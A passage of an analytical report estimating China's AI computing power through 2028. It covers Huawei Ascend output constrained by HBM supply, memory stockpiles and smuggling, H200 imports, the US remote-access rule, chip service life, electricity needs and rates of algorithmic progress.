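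Logic dies do not seem to be scarce. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an earlier SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 mm². With the die yield of 35% and a packaging yield of 80%, making a million Ascend 950s in 2026 would take about 4,200 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's advanced-wafer capacity. The study calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 with the HBM that CXMT could supply.

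### The memory stockpile

Huawei has been able to make far more chips than Chinese-made HBM would allow because Chinese firms bought foreign HBM while they could. The US announced controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total from all suppliers at 13 million.

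Epoch AI starts from that total to work out how much remained for 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and that 80% of packaging attempts succeed. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used stockpiled memory in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each. The calculation runs:

13 million stacks × 16 GB = 208 million GB in China

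208 million × 0.80 = 166.4 million GB for Huawei

(300,000 × 64) + (610,000 × 128) = 97.3 million GB in finished chips

97.3 million ÷ 0.80 = 121.6 million GB used, including failed packages

166.4 million − 121.6 million = 44.8 million GB left

44.8 million ÷ (128 ÷ 0.80) = 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs

The result is sensitive to its assumptions because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, enough would remain for only 150,000 chips, and if it received 90%, enough would remain for 410,000. Changing the packaging yield to 70% or 90% has the same effect. Patel and colleagues say that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but they count eight stacks per chip and allow for no losses. With Epoch AI's 80% assumptions for both the share of stacks received and the packaging yield, the total falls to about 1 million.

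Epoch AI then raises its figure from 280,000 to 430,000, reasoning that Huawei used smuggled HBM in its 2025 chips, which left part of the stockpile unused. It infers the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China, and assumes a price of $15 per GB. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative.

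### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory can support. The compute column below follows from the chips' rated speeds:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, including the part saved by smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
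| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The total is under 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and only 6% at the most favourable end of its ranges. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

Half of the units contain no HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The chip's memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C. Huawei therefore designed the chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads a request and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT, which has the same logic dies but suits training and the slower, more memory-intensive work of generating an answer.

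The 750,000 figure is a reported production target, and Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. The 950DT is more doubtful. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its own HBM came from. If none of the planned 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM appeared, Huawei's total compute would fall by only about 14%. A delay would matter much more for later years, when the stockpile is gone.

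Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the quoted price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next chip, the 960DT, and that most of it will be Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Smugglers attach the memory to useless processors to get it past export controls, then remove it in China, and many stacks crack or warp in the process.

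A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a stack of 24 to 36 GB, that is $110 to $170 per GB. If distributors now charge close to this, Epoch AI's price of $15 per GB is far too low, so it overestimates how much memory their extra revenue represents and how many chips contain smuggled HBM, which it puts at 80,000. However, The Information's report gives no volumes and relies heavily on anonymous dealers.

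### The path to 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's HBM production, which rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of this output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that Huawei gets all the HBM from XMC, which makes about a tenth as much as CXMT, and that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Treating the wafer figures as year-end levels and including this delay cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

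On these assumptions Huawei makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's 2028 forecast counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It leaves out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and chips without HBM, which account for most of the 2026 total of 880,000 H100e. Chips with Chinese HBM make up only about 120,000 of that total, so this part of production grows about eightfold in two years.

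The forecast may now be wrong to leave out the last of these. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans that later chips would use cheaper memory. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei announced two versions of its next chip, the 960DT for early 2027 and the 960PR for the third quarter of that year. If the 960PR also uses no HBM, and Huawei sells 750,000 of them in 2028, they would add about 760,000 H100e and nearly double the forecast. Huawei would still make less than 2% as much compute as Nvidia.

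The forecast growth in HBM depends partly on what the Chinese government does. Wang and colleagues note that CXMT earns more from ordinary memory than from HBM and gets over three times as much of it from each wafer. Its prospectus mentions no HBM project. They still expect government pressure to move more of its wafers to HBM. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog article, puts CXMT's shift to HBM at about 60,000 wafers a month, twice the SemiAnalysis figure for the end of 2026. That would roughly double the number of AI chips early in 2027 if yields stayed the same. Wang and colleagues show how they reached their lower figure, and CXMT's reported trouble producing HBM also supports it.

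In a rough and deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM, 18 times the level at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. TweakTown reports a lower published forecast of 1.41 million memory wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to between 8 and 13 million H100e if the other assumptions held.

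The scenario also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Epoch AI assumes it will perform 16 petaFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic with 384 GB of memory, three times as much arithmetic per GB as the 960DT. With the 960DT's ratio, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100e.

### Huawei's chip roadmap

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. The table gives speeds in 4-bit operations:

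| Chip | Planned launch | Speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | Not known | 14.4 TB/s |

The memory figures for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian news report. The other figures come from Epoch AI.

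The doubling will have to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. SMIC makes the 950 and will make the 960 on the same process, which fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. Its next process, probably for the 970, is only about 20% denser. TSMC can already fit about 224 million. Larger packages with more parts fail more often, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory.

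Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than planned. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, based on 35 petaFLOPS for Nvidia's chip and 2 for Huawei's 950. If the 960DT arrives on the new schedule, the ratio will be closer to 9.

The earlier launch may not raise total output, though. One 960DT uses as much memory as three 950DTs of the 96 GB version but does only twice as much arithmetic. While HBM is scarce, Huawei would get more computing power by continuing to make the smaller chip. Peddie also reports that Huawei has admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

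### From scarce memory to weak chips

To find out what limits Huawei most, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead in total output into two factors that multiply together, its lead in usable HBM and its lead in computing power per GB of that HBM. These figures count only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, so Nvidia's lead for 2026 is much larger than the 26 to 1 for Huawei's whole output.

| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
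|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Memory bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In 2026 the lack of memory accounts for most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. By 2028 CXMT and XMC are making much more HBM with better yields, while Nvidia has moved to much faster chips, so Huawei's lack of memory and its slower chips contribute almost equally to the gap. Even if Huawei obtained as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it would produce only a ninth as much computing power.

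Some of that second handicap is Huawei's choice. Going from a 96 GB 950DT to a 960DT reduces compute per GB by a third, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the rise from 2.7 to 9. Huawei could instead attach less memory to each logic die, and by SemiAnalysis's estimates SMIC has wafers to spare, though Epoch AI cautions that this could eventually make logic the bottleneck. Nvidia's compute per GB is uncertain too. Early reports gave its planned Rubin Ultra chip 1 TB of memory, but later ones mentioned as little as 192 GB, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. More memory per chip would reduce Nvidia's compute per GB.

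The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth than in compute. Bandwidth has improved more slowly from one generation of chips to the next, so being three or four years late puts Huawei less far behind. The total bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, while their total compute is only about 1% of Nvidia's even in 2028. Bandwidth is the more relevant measure for much inference.

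Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output without closing the gap with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's extreme case, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling that much implausible because it would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted, it would cost at least about $300 billion.

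### Why other forecasts differ

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Their estimate for chips with CXMT's memory, which assumed about 2 million stacks, is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. Epoch AI forecasts a higher total because it thinks more of the stockpile survived into 2026 and because it counts the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for the leading models and for large-scale inference. Their forecast shows that the bottleneck method can go wrong when a company short of one component redesigns its product to need less of it.

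McGuire built two scenarios from published production estimates instead of modeling components. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In the aggressive case, it makes twice as many in both years. Nvidia's output grows by half each year. Huawei's computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, falls to 1% in 2027 in the median case and 2% in the aggressive one.

These shares are close to Epoch AI's, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on the details of HBM supply. The scenarios are less useful for predicting how many chips Huawei can make. In the aggressive scenario, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027. At 96 GB each, these chips would need about 380 million GB of memory. That is more than the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI forecasts for Huawei even in 2028, so many of the chips would have to use LPDDR or smuggled memory.

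Investment banks are more optimistic about China. JPMorgan expects shipments of Chinese AI chips to rise from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million by 2028, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million*. The forecast covers companies such as Cambricon as well as Huawei. Epoch AI's figures for 2028 imply about 400 million GB of Chinese HBM, enough for 5 million chips only if they average about 80 GB each. That is possible if many of the chips are small or use other memory. But even if all 5 million were as powerful as a 960DT, they would total about 5 million H100e, a twentieth of Nvidia's expected output.

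Bernstein goes further and expects Chinese production to overtake Chinese demand in 2028. Aigazine reports the forecast as $91 billion of production against $88 billion of demand. Bernstein's reasoning differs from that of Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. The abstract of its *中国AI芯片大报告*, a long report on Chinese AI chips, bases the forecast on better chip designs and a rapid expansion of 7-nanometre production, the class of process that SMIC uses for Ascend chips. It also names logic and packaging as the main bottlenecks of 2025. New factories would solve a shortage of logic dies, but if HBM is the limit, they would mostly produce dies that Huawei cannot use.

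The evidence favours HBM as the main limit on production. Huawei's use of cheaper memory in the 950PR and its requests that customers find their own HBM are hard to explain if logic is the main limit. Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, which is otherwise optimistic about China, also concludes that HBM limits the number of Ascend chips. It expects the limit to ease soon because it forecasts that CXMT will ship the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026. Wang and colleagues, however, found that CXMT was still struggling with the simplest version of the previous generation, HBM3. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* considers logic, HBM and packaging all severely constrained.

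Bernstein's forecast is also in dollars, so it conflicts less with Epoch AI's than it seems to. At the September 2026 price of a 950DT, $91 billion would buy about 2.4 million cards, or only 1.2 million H100e. China could meet all the demand its companies can afford at that price and still produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

Forecasts of logic production also vary widely. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to increase its output of wafers at 7 nanometres and below fivefold over two years, to 100,000 a month, and to reach half a million by 2030. This implies a starting output of about 20,000 a month, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025. Huawei is adding two factories of its own. Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that Goldman Sachs expects the supply of wafers at 7 nanometres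 and below to grow by 46% a year from 2025 to 2035, and Chinese demand by 17%. At these rates, supply would grow 44-fold over ten years and demand about fivefold. The rates cover all advanced chips, including those for phones, and are little help in estimating how many AI chips will have memory.

### Chip stacking and lithography after 2030

Forecasts beyond 2030 depend on whether China can get around its lack of the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on wafers. Export controls keep China from buying them. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030, and expects SMIC to reach at most a 5-nanometre-class process by then.

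Huawei's alternative is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports that a phone chip it made this way in 2026 has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54% more than its predecessor. Huawei aims for 400 million in 2031, comparable with the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. The first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030.

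Stacking AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips, because AI chips have larger dies and produce far more heat. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would have two good layers, but only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would, before any failures in joining them. China has experienced packaging companies, and most tools for joining two layers are free of export controls. Huawei could also avoid stacking bad dies by testing them first, as long as it joins individual dies and not whole wafers. But even if Huawei succeeds, it may not close the gap with Nvidia, which expects to ship its own stacked chips in 2028, reportedly with much denser layers.

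Memory will run into the lithography problem too. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, a ChinaTalk study, Zakaria expects CXMT to be able to make HBM4 with older machines, though probably an inferior version. The next generation, HBM4E, would be difficult to make without EUV, both for the memory and the logic die at the bottom of each stack. Huawei may try a different design. It plans to present a custom HBM in February 2027 with twice as many data connections as the HBM4 standard, according to Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*. A conference paper can show that such a design works without showing that CXMT or anyone else can make millions of units.

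Forecasts of a steady rise in memory output also assume that China can keep buying or building the older kind of machine. According to an analysis that Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026, Chinese companies should be making enough of these machines by 2028 to produce ordinary memory and older kinds of logic chips. According to the same analysis, a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, could cut off foreign supplies before then and halt the expansion for a couple of years.

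## How does new supply change the total over several years?

Chinese factories supply only part of what China adds to its compute stock each year. Chinese companies also import chips, legally and otherwise, and rent them abroad, while some of their older chips fail or go out of use. The stock a year from now is therefore:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements and failures + domestic output + imports + change in rented capacity

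Every term is in H100e, and imports include smuggled chips. Rented capacity counts only as the change from the previous year, because a company that rents 1 million H100e this year and again next year still has only 1 million.

### From a finished chip to a working cluster

A chip can't be used until it is in a server that has been installed in a data centre and connected to power, cooling and a network. Cottier and Bye allowed four months for this when they estimated which chips were in Huawei's Horinger data centre. If a country's stock grows by 40% a year, a four-month delay leaves the working stock about 11% below the number of chips acquired. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap is 26%, because a larger share of the chips is new.

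Nvidia's H200s take a longer route to China than most chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Nvidia must then bring them into the United States, where they face a 25% tariff and independent testing, before exporting them to China. Many have gone no further than Hong Kong, which has too little power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Hong Kong had about 600,000 H200s in November 2026. At 1.5 kilowatts each, Epoch AI's figure for an H100, they would need 900 megawatts, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger.

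### How long chips stay in service

Meta published some of the best failure data in its 2024 paper on Llama 3, a family of language models. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 unplanned stops and faults in their HBM caused another 72. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Permanent losses are probably lower, since operators can restart or repair some of the chips, but training also puts an unusually heavy load on chips.

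Company accounts suggest that servers last five or six years. Microsoft and Alphabet have spread the cost of their servers over six years. In 2025 Meta moved to five and a half, while Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving quickly. These figures are weak evidence of when chips stop working or being useful, because assuming a longer life also raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that two to three years would be more realistic.

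Owners often keep chips for longer than any of these periods. Microsoft's cloud service offered Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, until 2025. In China, where new chips are scarce, owners have even more reason to keep old ones. In 2024, smugglers were still bringing in A100s, a model from 2020. Owners are also unlikely to scrap chips whose prices are rising quickly. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

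A longer service life matters most to a country whose purchases are growing slowly. If purchases grow by a factor g each year and every chip lasts L years, then:

stock = latest year's purchases × (1 − g^(−L)) ÷ (1 − 1/g)

When purchases don't grow at all, the stock is simply L years' worth of them. The table measures the stock in multiples of the latest year's purchases:

| Growth in purchases | Stock if chips last 3 years | Stock if chips last 6 years | Share of the larger stock more than 3 years old |
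|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 1.5 times a year | 2.11 | 2.74 | 23% |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.56 | 1.66 | 6% |

Doubling the life of chips adds 30% to the stock in the middle case but only 6% in the fastest-growing one. A forecaster who assumes too short a chip life will therefore underestimate China's stock by a larger percentage than America's.

### The 2026 forecast

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Nvidia's B300 has about the same 8-bit speed as its B200, so each is worth roughly 2.5 H100e. The forecast therefore comes to about 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million:

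| Channel | Share of total | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 60% | 480,000 |
| Huawei Ascend chips made in China | 25% | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad through proxies | 15% | 120,000 |

Grunewald estimated that the total would be enough to train at once about six models on the scale of Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. But a single campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Texas will hold nearly as much computing power. The forecast leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent, because the companies don't own them. Grunewald thought ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle, in South-East Asia, might alone reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer.

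### How many H200s reached China?

The H200 forecast depended on decisions by both the American and Chinese governments. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications case by case. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and by May BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

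Many of these chips were not H200s. EconoTimes itemises approvals for 272,000 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips, so at most about 579,000 of the 879,000 were Nvidia's. The largest Nvidia approvals were for 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives a limit of 100,000 H200s per company. The congressional records are better evidence of what was allowed in May, though BIS may have raised the limit later.

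BIS listed all these approvals as "Approved, not shipped" on 11 May. Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. China's economic planning agency had to approve each purchase, and regulators told companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border, to protect demand for Chinese chips. In July The Information reported that China might let in fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training only.

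ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in the summer. By early November several large internet companies had received about that many, and smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a somewhat higher total. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not say how many chips that was, but at an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 each, it would be about 70,000 to 95,000. Some of them may still be in Hong Kong.

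That revenue is too small to have paid for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it would come to only $4,000 per chip. Nvidia or its distributors therefore probably still own most of them. The chips should not yet count as part of China's stock, but they could enter it quickly. If Beijing let them all in, they would add a third to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China at the end of 2025.

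On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive six days later, so the halt may not last.

Legal H200 imports for 2026 will thus probably be less than a fifth of the 480,000 Grunewald forecast. If the rest of the forecast were right, China would acquire about 400,000 H100e, close to the bottom of the range. But Epoch AI now expects Huawei alone to produce 880,000 H100e, more than four times Grunewald's figure for Ascend chips made in China, because it expects the HBM shortage to limit Huawei less than Grunewald did. Using Epoch AI's figure raises the total to almost 1.1 million H100e. Grunewald's forecast may therefore prove too low overall, even though its largest item was far too high.

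Weaker Nvidia chips could add to imports in 2027. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card had as much computing power as an H20, or 0.15 H100e, the order would add about 450,000 H100e.

### The new rule on rented chips

The US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and could shrink the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) describes it as aligning remote access with the existing limits on physical exports. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to a summary by the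 law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is low. The rule sets it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second × 8 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

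Grunewald estimates that ByteDance's cluster with Oracle could be more than 800 times as large. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so operators can't easily avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites. It also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer or user is American, which will make it harder to build new capacity for Chinese customers there.

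How much rented capacity China loses depends on how many licences BIS grants. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos or products for users, which could help ByteDance keep some of its capacity. At worst, China could lose nearly all of the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates it rents.

### Two paths to the end of 2028

The effect of imports is easier to see by comparing two projections that are otherwise identical. Both start from ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, including the 1 million rented abroad. Both assume that rented capacity stays the same and that 10% of the chips inside China go out of use each year, slightly more than the fault rate in Meta's data.

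Domestic output is 1.1 million H100e in 2026. This is Epoch AI's figure for Huawei plus about 30% for other Chinese designers, based on their ratio to Huawei in ChinaTalk's count. For 2028, Huawei's output is Epoch AI's forecast of just under 1 million, plus 760,000 for chips without HBM. Adding the same 30% for other designers brings the total to 2.3 million. The 2027 figure is between these two totals.

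Smugglers bring in 400,000 H100e a year on both paths, about midway between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. Legal imports are 100,000 in 2026, and on the path with small imports they then stop. On the path with large imports, all 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell to China arrive in 2027 and 2028, each counted as one H100e. Those imports would require both governments to change course.

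| Million H100e | Chips in China at start of year | Retired | Made in China | Imported | Chips in China at end of year | Total with rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, both paths | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 2027, small imports | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 2028, small imports | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 2027, large imports | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
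| 2028, large imports | 6.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

China's total almost triples in three years with small imports and quadruples with large ones, which makes the final figure about 40% higher. Losing all rented capacity would take 1 million H100e off either total. The retirement rate matters about as much. With small imports, the chips inside China would total 8.1 million H100e by the end of 2028 if none were retired, and 6.2 million if 20% were retired each year.

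### Absolute growth and world share

China's share of world compute falls on both paths because world supply is growing faster. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, which is You's figure, each year's sales make up 60% of all chips sold to date. The world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would include about 12 million sold that year, and sales would reach 30 million in 2026, 75 million in 2027 and 188 million in 2028. If 10% of the stock is retired each year, the world would have about 294 million H100e at the end of 2028.

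Nvidia's revenue growth shows little sign of slowing. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Newer chips generally provide more computing power per dollar, so the compute it sold probably grew faster than its revenue. Licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of the data-centre revenue.

Sales growth of 2.5-fold a year may still be too fast to last until 2028, so the table also gives China's share if sales only double each year:

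| Growth in world sales | World stock, end of 2028 (million H100e) | China's share, small imports | China's share, large imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 294 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 times a year | 173 | 4.7% | 6.5% |

China's share at the start, measured the same way, is 14%. With small imports, China would keep that share only if world sales averaged no more than about 16 million H100e a year from 2026 to 2028. With large imports, the limit would be about 24 million a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million in 2026.

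### Electricity

Electricity is more likely to slow growth in the United States than in China. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e of rated computing power, more than twice the B200's 0.84 or so. This raises running costs, but China has few enough Huawei chips that it can supply the power. Even if every chip inside China were as inefficient as the 910C, the 7.1 million H100e on the path with small imports would need about 14 gigawatts. Officially, China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Much of that was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their full capacity, but the margin is still large.

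The United States added only about 50 gigawatts in 2024, and it has far more chips to power. If American data centres kept their 72% share of the world's AI compute and world sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would hold about 210 million H100e by the end of 2028. At the B200's efficiency, they would need nearly 180 gigawatts, more than a third of the country's current average electricity use. Newer chips will need less power per H100e, but even half as much would be hard to supply in time, since new power plants and grid connections often take years. Developers may respond by building more data centres in other countries. If they can't build enough, the world's AI compute will grow more slowly and China's share will fall less steeply.

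## How fast do better algorithms raise what a fixed stock can train?

On the path with small imports, the compute available to Chinese companies nearly triples between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. If training methods improve threefold a year over those three years, the same amount of compute will achieve 27 times as much by the end. The assumption about algorithms therefore affects the projection more than any assumption about chips, and the evidence for it is weaker.

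### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express progress in training methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to train a model to a certain level, and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. At a constant yearly rate, the gains multiply:

gain after t years = (gain per year)^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer can repeat a training result after three years with 1/27 of the compute (3³ = 27). Training DeepSeek's V3 took the equivalent of about two months on 2,000 H800s. With methods 27 times as efficient, the same chips could train an equally good model in a little over two days.

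The gain covers anything that reduces the compute needed, including better training data as well as better model designs and training procedures.

### Estimates from past models

To measure how fast algorithms have improved using past models, researchers need each model's release date, training compute and capability. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and the best models score close to full marks on most benchmarks within a year or two.

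The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models sit at any one level, so the results can be absurd. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release. Compounded over a year, that implies a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

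Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. The best-known such study (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds a total gain of about 22,000 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the study found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the source of the widely used figure of about threefold a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

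The study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. But some have better algorithms and data than others, and if those laboratories also use the most compute, the effect of their methods is hard to separate from the effect of their compute. Ho accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the short life of benchmarks. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Models that share some tests connect those that share none, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. They then assumed that:

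capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Taken separately, the three Llama generations give gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and their 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50. Compounded over three years, that range runs from no gain to a gain of 125,000 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the highest estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

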